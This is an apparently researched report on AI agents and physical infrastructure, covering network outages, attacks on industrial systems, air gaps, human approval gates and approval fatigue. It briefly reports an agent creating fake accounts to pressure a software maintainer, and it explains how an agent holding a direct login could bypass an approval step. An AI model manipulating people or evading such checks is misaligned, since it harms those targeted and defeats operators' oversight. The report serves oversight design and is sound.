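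Satellite operators can decide where their service works. In 2022 SpaceX declined a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Russian-occupied Crimea. A software fault can affect as many customers as a company decision. In July 2025 a failure in Starlink's internal software cut off users around the world for about two and a half hours.

### Mobile networks open to developers

Mobile operators have begun to offer outside developers standard APIs for some network functions through a programme called Open Gateway. The GSMA, the operators' trade body, launched it in 2023 with 21 operators, according to RCR Wireless' *API ambitions actualized* (2025). Participating operators' share of the world's mobile connections rose from just over 65% in June 2024 to about 75% that December, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Open Gateway State of the Market H2 2024* (2024), and had nearly reached 80% by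 the first half of 2025. The share had grown little more by March 2026, when 86 operator groups with 80% of connections had joined, according to Calvert's *From Ambition to Execution* (2026).

Many of these APIs only supply information. For example, a bank can check whether somebody has recently moved a customer's number to a new SIM card, which can be a sign of fraud. Other APIs change how the network treats a connection. An application can request better performance for an online payment, a drone or an autonomous vehicle. None of the functions Calvert describes would let a developer shut down a mast or disconnect a stranger's phone. Carriers control those actions through their own management systems.

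The 80% figure counts the connections of every operator that has joined, including those whose customers can't use most of the APIs yet. Calvert counts more than 300 commercial launches of 20 APIs in 65 markets, less than a quarter of the at least 1,300 there would be if every API were available in every market. The GSMA has since folded the programme into two working groups amid concerns about slow growth (TelcoTitans' *GSMA repositions Open Gateway programme after ‘successful three years’*). But demand seems to be broadening. GSMA Intelligence (2026) finds that APIs for connection quality, location and device data are becoming more popular alongside fraud checks.

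Telefónica and Nokia have tested agents that find and combine these APIs on their own, partly through MCP. In Calvert's example, a fraud-prevention agent could query several carriers about a suspicious SIM card without involving a person. These are pilots and demonstrations, and there seem to be no figures for how often agents use the APIs commercially.

### Three accidents

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, though it included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to restart them by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations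 were online again. Delta Air Lines had cancelled about 7,000 flights by then.

The Amazon outage of October 2025 began with an error in the internet naming records for DynamoDB, a database that many other services in Amazon's cloud business, AWS, need. Automated programs update these records. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program checked that its set of records was current, but it ran unusually slowly, and by the time it applied the set, it was replacing a newer one. Another program then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address. Agents that check their permissions only at start-up can similarly act on permissions that are out of date.

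The automation couldn't repair the error, so engineers restored the records by hand in just over two and a half hours. Most services took nearly 12 more hours to recover fully. Servers that were already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones because the system that manages Amazon's machines had built up more work than it could finish. Engineers had no established procedure for this and worked slowly to avoid making it worse.

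The outage affected people far from any Amazon data centre. Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones or silence, and the messaging service Signal was crippled for hours (heise online's *AWS Outage*). Some customers couldn't sign in to manage their own systems, and for almost three hours they couldn't open a support request either. An agent or human administrator with the right credentials would still have been unable to act.

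Several large systems failed within a few days of each other in November 2026. A Microsoft outage on the 12th interrupted email and other services at police departments, courts and hospitals. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency also had problems that week or early the next. US officials saw "zero" indication that the failures were linked or caused by attackers, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). AI may still indirectly affect how often outages happen. It helps people find security flaws, which companies then hurry to fix, and hasty fixes can cause new faults.

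The most visible failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, when a network run by the contractor L3Harris became unstable at 17 of the 22 US centres that direct aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked two remote sites that appeared to be sending too much data (Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

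L3Harris blames incompatible network equipment. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied one of the devices, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Neither company says that anyone was trying to stop a plane.

Airlines needed days to recover from those few hours because aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted about 17,850 cancellations over three days, including international flights (Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*). The FAA's figure is about 12,462, and it cautions that the grounding did not directly cause all of them.

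Accidents like these are far more common than attacks on the same scale. Whittaker (2026), drawing on more than a decade of covering security, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that the cause of a big outage is almost never an attack. That is one journalist's experience, but it fits these cases. The CrowdStrike update, for example, came from a company whose customers had installed its software to protect their machines. An agent with good intentions and too much authority over a shared system therefore deserves as much attention as a malicious one.

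### Attacks on a satellite network and on carriers

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops began their full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack disabled tens of thousands of modems that used Viasat's KA-SAT satellite. Several thousand were in Ukraine, and customers across Europe lost their connections. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity automatically. The satellite was undamaged. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, and Enercon needed almost two months to reconnect about 95% of the turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

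The attack seems to have been aimed at Ukrainian military communications, so the turbines were probably not the target. Their owners lost contact with them because they used the same satellite service.

Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to the Chinese government, spied on telecoms networks without causing any known outage. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American telecoms companies among its victims. The group collected records of calls and messages involving more than a million people, listened to some calls and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries.

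The recovery time for a spying campaign is hard to determine. AT&T and Verizon said in late December 2024 that their networks were clear, but weeks earlier US officials could not predict when carriers would completely remove the intruders. Access deep inside a carrier might also let someone interrupt service, though there is no public evidence that Salt Typhoon tried.

### People as part of the network

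Some messages can change what a whole population does. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. Many people ran for shelter. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no message ready for a false alarm.

Few people have access to a public warning system, but almost anyone can send ordinary messages or make calls through an API. Agents already do this at work. Fura Freight's agent, for example, negotiates with trucking firms by phone. A request to the right person can also substitute for technical access. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals faked the employee's colleagues. The criminals didn't need to get into the payment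 system because the employee already had access.

Agents can also pay people to do things. Andon Labs, which tests agents by letting them run small businesses, gave one called Luna $100,000, a company card and a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers. At a café the company also runs, an agent advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Fortune (2026)).

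Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker, people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months, and a co-founder thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. Luna is an agent that directs real physical work, but as a demonstration by a company that watches it closely and accepts legal responsibility.

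### A marketplace for hiring people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, advertises itself as a place where agents can hire people for tasks such as collecting a package or inspecting a shopfront. Agents can post tasks through an API or an MCP server. By early December, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles, but agents' demand for workers appears to be much smaller than that number suggests.

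On 20 February 2026 the site had 303 public listings, which had attracted 50,953 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of the listings had come through the API or MCP. A person can use either, so some of the 99 may not have involved an AI agent. The 99 would also exclude any listings that agents posted through a browser, since those would look like a person's. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired.

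A larger study three months later suggests that much of the work must be done in person. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and removed advertisements and other posts that didn't offer a task. Of the 779 that remained, 48.5% required physical action. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779, though the cancellations don't show whether anyone had done the work.

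Only 72 of the 779 listings were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, and they came from 20 account names. The labels aren't reliable evidence either way. In the February data, all 99 listings submitted through the API or MCP were labelled as human. The study also covered two rival sites, which had one listing between them. They had four when YeckehZaare checked again in August.

These numbers could underestimate how often agents arrange physical work. An agent with a browser and a payment card can book a courier or a plumber on an ordinary website, and nobody would record the booking as an agent hiring a person. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a September 2026 review, cautions against generalising from the early RentAHuman results until they have been repeated on other platforms.

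Marketplaces can screen the tasks they're asked to arrange. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules on the February listings, and the rules flagged 52 as possible abuse, with one false alarm. The site had no such screening at the time. The September review recommends that marketplaces also consider related tasks together, because a worker who sees only one of them may not know what it's for.

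### How well AI persuades

Paying someone is often enough to get a harmless errand done. Persuasion matters more when the person has a reason to refuse, which is why Vermeer's team at RAND included it among the abilities an AI would need to cause human extinction. In a UK test in July 2026, an agent created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. It found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially informative because they required people to give up money, not just agree with an argument.

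Another experiment found a much weaker effect when the persuasion was covert. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, participants' opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

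The two studies are compatible. AI can apparently be very persuasive when someone spends a whole conversation on one question, while occasional remarks during other tasks may be too brief or too rare to matter. An agent that wants a particular person's help would presumably ask directly, so the results showing stronger persuasion are more relevant here.

But neither experiment asked anyone to break a rule at work. A pump technician asked by phone to override a safety limit could lose their job by agreeing, and they can hang up and call the control room to check that the request is real.

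## Systems kept off the network

An AI agent can phone a technician at almost any plant, but it can't send a command to a controller with no outside connection. Owners of dangerous or secret systems have relied on this separation for decades, though it is rarely complete because people still have to monitor, repair and update the equipment.

### From an air gap to a written rule

There are four main kinds of separation, listed here from strongest to weakest:

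| Separation | What it stops | What can still get in | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap: no connection at all | Every command sent over a network | Anything a person carries in or plugs in | Staff must visit to take readings, change settings and install updates |
| One-way gateway: data leaves and nothing returns | Every command sent through the gateway | Anything a person carries in or plugs in | Special hardware; no remote control or repair |
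| Separate network with a guarded crossing | Traffic that breaks the crossing's rules | Harmful commands that the rules allow | Equipment and staff to maintain and watch the crossing |
| Separate network by policy only | Connections by people who follow the policy | Anything that a mistake or a broken rule lets through | Very little at first |

A one-way gateway has a transmitter on the protected side, a receiver on the other side and no return path. The NCSC points out that a wrong software setting can't reverse it. If a plant sends out a water tank's level through such a gateway, an AI agent outside can read the level and recommend starting a pump, but someone inside has to start it. The agent can't request a new reading, because the request would have to travel inwards. The NCSC suggests copying the plant's records through the gateway to an outside database, which office software can search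 freely.

Some engineers install a second gateway facing inwards so that programs on the two sides can exchange requests and replies. The NCSC advises against this if ordinary software on the protected side has to process whatever arrives. Together, the two one-way gateways would in effect form a two-way connection.

At sites that allow controlled connections from outside, a supplier who needs to repair a machine connects to an intermediary computer, which checks the supplier's identity, records the session and relays permitted traffic. The operator can switch the connection off between repairs. High-security sites may add hardware that checks the structure of every incoming message. These measures do little to stop a properly formed command sent with a valid login, for example by an agent whose owner gave it too much access.

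Plant and office computers separated by policy often share cables and switches, with software settings to keep their traffic apart. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that people can get these settings wrong or write access rules that allow too much access. A policy may also be just an instruction not to plug in a laptop.

### What the nuclear power rules require

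The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required nuclear power plants to protect their digital safety, security and emergency systems from cyberattack since 2009. The rule sets the result that plants must achieve and doesn't specifically require an air gap.

The NRC revised its guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, in 2023. The draft of that revision describes one acceptable design, with five levels of protection. Safety and security systems belong in the innermost level, and data can only flow outwards from the two innermost levels. A one-way gateway isn't enough by itself, according to the draft, because it doesn't protect against a supplier's infected equipment or a person with physical access.

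Plants don't have to follow the guide. Only one of the 55 operating US plants used it to write its security plan, and the other 54 used an industry template that the regulator accepts, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). The audit describes the plants' critical systems as isolated from external networks, including the internet. This general description of the industry is weaker evidence than a test of every connection at every plant.

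Inspectors found hundreds of deficiencies in two rounds of inspections at 55 plants between 2022 and 2025. That makes about 110 inspections, with an average of probably at least two deficiencies each. Deficiencies can include missing records as well as missing safeguards, so the total doesn't measure how often isolation failed. The auditors considered the inspection programme fundamentally robust, though eight of its 24 qualified inspectors had less than a year's experience.

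Since January 2026, each plant has been inspected every three years instead of every two, which reduces the national total from 27 inspections a year to 19. On each visit, a team spends a week on site and examines three critical systems, according to NRC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the procedure that inspectors follow. A typical plant has hundreds of systems, although many aren't critical. Inspectors may select equipment such as one-way gateways and the stations where staff check portable media.

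Incident reports don't fill the gap. The NRC (2026) acknowledges in a proposal to change its security rules that no plant has ever notified it under its rule for cyber events. Plants have used the general channels for safety and security events instead, so the lack of notifications under the cyber rule doesn't show that no cyber events occurred.

The proposal, published in June 2026, would also cut about 19% of the security controls in the guide to focus on safety and security instead of general computer hygiene. Staff currently must keep documents about plant security on standalone computers. The proposal would let approved users view them over a network, with safeguards against copying. The regulator says the current restriction is a significant burden, especially for companies designing new reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism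 Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal as a whole would dramatically weaken protection against terrorist attacks.

Future reactors may be less isolated than today's. Some designers of small reactors want to operate them remotely, with few or no staff on site. The NRC's draft guide *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), for plants that choose a newer and more flexible cybersecurity rule, allows for remote operation, autonomous operation and AI. The owner would have to analyse both the plant's functions and its individual systems to show that the protections were sufficient. Isolation at existing plants therefore seems to be partly a custom that suits older reactors.

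### Nuclear weapons and classified networks

Governments keep most details of nuclear weapons command secret. A strict air gap around the whole system would be impossible, because an order has to reach submarines, bombers and missile silos. The realistic form of isolation is a dedicated network with no route from the public internet. Old equipment may have helped keep these systems isolated. In 2016 GAO reported that a US system for coordinating nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks, which the Air Force replaced in 2019.

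Several governments have publicly committed to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but the commitments differ in scope:

- In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.
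- In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- A US law passed in December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

The agreement between Biden and Xi is the narrowest, since it covers the decision but not the information that leads to it. A leader could make the final choice after software had wrongly reported incoming missiles. The two 2022 commitments also cover information, but they do not prohibit AI from analysing sensor data if people remain involved. None of the four requires an air gap, and outsiders cannot check whether governments comply. Russia doesn't seem to have made a comparable commitment.

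Classified computer networks are better documented. The US government has separate networks for secret and top secret material, and data may move between networks with different classification levels only through devices approved for that purpose. In 2008 malicious software on a flash drive infected both classified and unclassified US military networks. The Pentagon then banned flash drives for more than a year.

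AI models can also run inside an isolated network. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a system with no internet connection. This isolation protects the agencies' secrets and keeps outsiders from directing the model. An agent could still affect other systems on the same network, to the extent that its tools and permissions allow.

### Safety systems that share a network

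IEC 61511, an international standard that many chemical and energy plants follow, requires the main controls to be separate enough that they can't compromise the safety system. It also requires owners to assess security risks. But it doesn't prohibit a network connection between the two systems, which companies may want so that operators can see both on one screen and engineers can maintain both from one computer.

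A plant can therefore comply with the standard and still have a safety system that someone can reach over a network. CISA recommends putting the main controls and the safety systems in separate network zones so that an intruder who reaches one can't easily reach the other. It has no figures for how many plants do this.

### How connections get past the gap

Isolated equipment still breaks down, and the technician who comes to fix it usually brings a laptop. In 2012 a technician's USB drive infected the turbine controls at an American power plant during planned maintenance, delaying the plant's restart by about three weeks, according to the US government's industrial cyber response team. The infection seems to have been accidental. The technician was there to update the equipment, which would not have required a USB drive if the turbine had been on a network.

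For this reason, the NRC draft tells nuclear plants to protect standalone systems as carefully as connected ones. It also notes that staff may connect a system without realising it, because so many ordinary devices now have communications built in.

Other connections are made deliberately and then forgotten. In January 2003 a computer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's link that bypassed the plant's firewall. Staff lost a display of safety information for nearly five hours, but the reactor was already shut down and they had older instruments that didn't depend on the network. CISA raised a similar concern about undocumented modems after the 2026 water attacks. Radio links can be just as easy to miss, because they may not appear on a site's network diagram.

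People also connect isolated systems to get live data from them. A one-way gateway could supply the data, but an ordinary two-way link is often cheaper and allows remote repairs. These links can accumulate until a network still described as isolated has a dozen outside connections.

Figures presented to the US Congress in 2011 suggest that industrial control networks were commonly connected to business networks. Sean McGurk, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, said that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, its staff had never found a control network that was fully separate from the company's business network. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two. The companies weren't a random sample, the figures are 15 years old, and a link to an office network isn't the same as exposure to the internet. Still, if complete separation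 had been common, the staff should have found at least one example.

In 2015 the British think tank Chatham House published a study of cybersecurity at civil nuclear sites in several countries, based partly on interviews with 30 practitioners. Some described remote connections that site managers had forgotten or never known about. The interviews show that this problem occurred even in an industry known for caution, though they can't establish how common it was.

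These findings are hard to compare with the 2026 audit of US plants, which describes critical systems as isolated. Both could be right, because US plants must document their critical systems' connections and undergo regular inspections, while rules elsewhere vary. A claim that a site has an air gap is much better evidence if someone has recently traced the cables.

### Stuxnet and the isolated plant

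Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, which had no known connection to the internet. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the plant lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

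Someone probably carried the software into the plant, knowingly or not, but there is no confirmed public account of how. Operators then saw normal readings while the centrifuges were failing. An air gap doesn't reveal that something has crossed it, and may even make people slower to suspect an attack.

The isolation still seems to have made the attack much harder. The people behind Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of one plant and couldn't count on directing the software once it was inside. The attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 used far more basic methods. Iran replaced the damaged machines and continued enriching uranium, so even a very expensive operation caused only a temporary setback. Stuxnet also infected an estimated 100,000 computers outside the plant, according to the security company Symantec, but caused no known physical damage there.

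### Triton and the last line of defence

The Triton malware, which CISA calls Trisis, reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. American prosecutors say the attack caused two emergency shutdowns. Nobody was hurt. In 2022 the United States announced charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute.

The safety system apparently detected a fault in itself and stopped the plant, as its designers intended. The company lost production, but the process remained safe. Safety systems may not always fail this way. Prosecutors say the attackers intended to stop the system from working properly, which could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The shutdowns suggest that the attackers made an error.

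Triton matters for AI agents because engineers often justify giving software more control of a plant by saying that an independent safety system will catch its mistakes. That argument holds only if neither the software nor anyone using its credentials can reach the safety system. Some older protections, such as spring-loaded relief valves, avoid this problem because they open under excess pressure and network commands cannot stop them.

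### Current advice is to manage connections

The NCSC and its partner agencies published eight principles for connecting industrial systems in January 2026. Before adding a connection, an owner is supposed to record why it is necessary, what could go wrong, which senior person accepts the risk and whether it would make the site harder to isolate later. Equipment inside the plant should start every connection, so that it never has to accept one from outside. Systems for monitoring, analysis and business should be able to observe the plant but not control it, and the same limit would apply to an AI agent at head office.

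The NCSC treats full isolation mainly as an emergency measure. If a supplier has been hacked, a well-organised site can cut off only that supplier, while a site with a simpler network may have to disconnect everything. A site with one-way gateways can block all incoming traffic while still sending out readings, which matters if a grid operator depends on them. The agencies want owners to test these plans regularly and to check that suppliers' contracts allow for engineers to come in person.

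The American guide from April 2026 applies zero trust to industrial systems. Under this approach, no user or device gets access merely because it is on the internal network. Each has to prove its identity and receives only the access it needs, on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside. CISA and the other agencies behind the guide acknowledge that office versions of zero trust can't be used unchanged in a plant. Many old controllers can't check anyone's identity, so other equipment has to do it for them. Operators also need a way to bypass the checks in an emergency.

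The guide tells owners not to buy equipment that relies on an air gap alone for its security, because people can be wrong about how isolated the equipment is. It still treats air gaps as one useful layer of protection, and it recommends that each part of a plant be able to keep running without outside networks.

Both documents therefore treat managed connection as normal. When the FBI told utilities to take controllers off the public internet after the July water attacks, it still explained how to keep remote access through a secure gateway. This is sensible advice for a company with hundreds of unstaffed sites, which can't send someone to each one every day. If the company banned connections outright, its engineers might well add unmonitored ones.

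The case for a guarded network connection is weaker for small operators, because it needs constant updates, carefully managed accounts and someone to read the alerts. The NCSC describes its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements, and a two-person public works department like Braham's may never achieve them. Disconnecting the equipment removes the need for those updates, but someone then has to be on site whenever it needs adjusting.

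## Where a person must still approve or act

A worker who drives out to adjust a disconnected pump is a human gate, because the pump's setting can't change until someone arrives. Other gates need only a click. They differ in what the person does and in what happens when nobody responds:

| What the person does | Example | If nobody responds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a proposed action | An agent proposes starting a pump and an operator confirms | The pump stays off | The operator agrees without checking |
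| Supervises, with power to stop the action | An agent runs the pumps while an operator watches | The agent carries on | The operator notices too late |
| Turns a physical switch | An engineer turns a key before anyone can change a controller's program | The program stays the same | Someone leaves the key in the wrong position |
| Does the work by hand | A worker opens a valve with a wheel | The valve stays shut | Nobody trained is available |

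Supervision is the only one of these in which an action goes ahead if the person isn't paying attention. It becomes a gate only if the software has to stop and wait at certain points. It suits actions that are easy to undo, such as editing a document, much better than it suits opening a dam.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

An operator needs enough time to decide. If a tank's supply will last until morning, the operator can safely take ten minutes to decide whether to start a pump. Share trading is too fast for that, so it relies on automatic limits and trading halts.

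The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If an agent misreads a sensor and reports that a tank is nearly empty, an operator who sees only that report will probably agree to fill the tank. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. An independent measurement might have exposed Stuxnet's false readings at Natanz sooner.

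Refusing must also be a realistic option. Stopping a production line may cost the company a lot of money, and a night-shift operator is less likely to do it if managers treat every false alarm as a mistake.

Finally, the software must have no other way to carry out the action. Suppose an agent's app asks for approval before starting a pump, but the agent also has a login that the control server accepts directly. The agent could then bypass the app and start the pump without approval. A stronger design puts the check in the control server, which rejects any command that an operator hasn't approved.

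### How much freedom people give agents

In 2025, most companies seemed to let agents take only a few steps at a time. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey that Stein cites, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected 306 responses from people building agents. Respondents for 60 of the 86 systems in use or on trial said how many steps the agent took before a person intervened. The agent took at most ten steps in 68% of those 60 systems, and fewer than five in 47%.

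The percentages are rough. Even if the 60 systems had been a random sample, the 68% could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction, and the researchers recruited many respondents through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks. The number of steps measures how long an agent works alone, not how much it can change, because a search and a payment can each count as one step.

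Of 20 teams interviewed, one has an agent that investigates software faults and writes reports but can't alter the live system. Another team's agent recommends repairs for engineers to carry out. Sixteen of the 20 fix the overall sequence of tasks in advance, and the only team that lets its agent explore freely confines it to a test environment.

These teams limit their agents mainly because they don't find them reliable enough. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development priority, and 3% chose governance. Companies may therefore relax the limits as models improve, and many have probably done so since the survey closed in October 2025. But Pan and colleagues think companies could still choose to keep people regularly involved.

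Users already relax the limits as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from users gradually changing the settings to suit their preferences.

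Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's request and the point where it stops. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions to supervising. In programming this is often reasonable, because people can test code before anyone relies on it. Anthropic expects the change to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

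In the sample of almost a million tool calls from Anthropic's business customers, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Complex tasks take many steps, which makes it impractical for a person to approve each one, and mistakes are also more likely on these tasks.

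Agents can also stop to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This is useful, but it isn't the same as a required approval step, because the agent chooses when to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not choose the right moments.

### Approval fatigue

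People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. People may read plans more carefully because they come up less often and matter more to them, although users can also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

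Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job in a test environment. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen at least 50 requests.

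Anthropic compared the testers with an automated check that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both on every command would have stopped 943. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that the software flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test that.

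Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it sells the agent and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A programmer might be more careful with a company's live database, and a plant operator more careful still. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were the same throughout.

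Users who tire of approval requests also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written at least one standing rule that let some commands run without a request. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. A company that requires approval for every action may end up with less control than one that requires it only for important actions, because its staff have a stronger reason to turn the requests off.

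### What nine agencies advise for industrial plants

In 2025, the US agencies CISA, the FBI and the NSA published guidance on AI in industrial systems with agencies from six other countries. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, mainly because these models can invent plausible but false information, which could lead an operator to run equipment in an unsafe state.

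Models have improved since December 2025, but the advice still seems sound. Engineers test a safety system by checking how it responds to known conditions. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same input can produce different outputs, and it is often hard to find out why a model gave a particular answer. The agencies also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that most international technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial plants.

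For other decisions, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They are less worried about software that only makes recommendations, because a plant can review those recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes. Software that acts directly can make a problem worse before anyone notices, so the agencies suggest requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor gives a different reading.

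Plants are supposed to be able to keep running without the AI. At a pumping station, the controller could return to a fixed schedule when an agent stops responding or sends a pressure setting outside the permitted range. If the schedule fails too, staff would run the pumps by hand. Owners are supposed to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant switches over, and to include AI failures in their emergency plans.

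All of this is voluntary, and much of it is general. The agencies don't specify how much time an operator should get to decide or which actions always need approval. A large utility can work these out with its own engineers, but a small one may need its equipment supplier to do it.

### Europe's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is due to make human oversight a legal duty for some of these systems. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must design such systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them safely. Organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

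An agent that schedules pumps to save electricity might not count as a safety component under the Act. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action of an AI system that runs infrastructure, so an owner could comply through supervision alone.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for this group of systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the supporting technical standards weren't ready.

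### Keys that software can't turn

Many industrial controllers have a key switch that determines whether anyone can change their program remotely. After the July 2026 attacks on water systems, the FBI and the EPA advised owners to keep these switches in the position that blocks changes to the program, configuration and built-in software. Staff should turn the key only for an update and turn it back immediately afterwards. Before locking the controller, they should check its program, because the switch would also protect a program that had already been altered.

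A physical key switch can have all the qualities of a good human approval step. The engineer who turns it has time to think on the way to the site and can inspect the equipment on arrival. An agent with a stolen password can't turn the key. The agencies' advice also covers software-only switches, but these are less secure because a program might be able to change them.

The controller's key switch protects its program but doesn't necessarily stop ordinary commands. A remote operator, or an agent with the operator's login, may still be able to start a pump. Blocking those commands requires a different switch, such as the one at a typical pumping station that puts the pumps under local control.

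Keys also slow down updates. A utility with 100 remote stations has to send someone to each one to install an update, and an engineer who expects another update next week may be tempted to leave the switch open. That removes the safeguard without any attack, and perhaps without a record. A utility could reduce this risk by displaying each switch's position in its control centre, if the controller reports it.

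### How long a plant could run by hand

Manual operation is both a step that requires a person and a fallback, but it is less dependable than its success in Minnesota might suggest. The SANS Institute asked 696 people who work in industrial security whether their critical operations could continue safely by hand, without central computer control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially and 40% didn't know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

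Two days is an easy test compared with how long some outages last. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey put a site or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. An outage of one system doesn't always force a plant into manual operation, but these figures suggest that some plants would have to run by hand for weeks.

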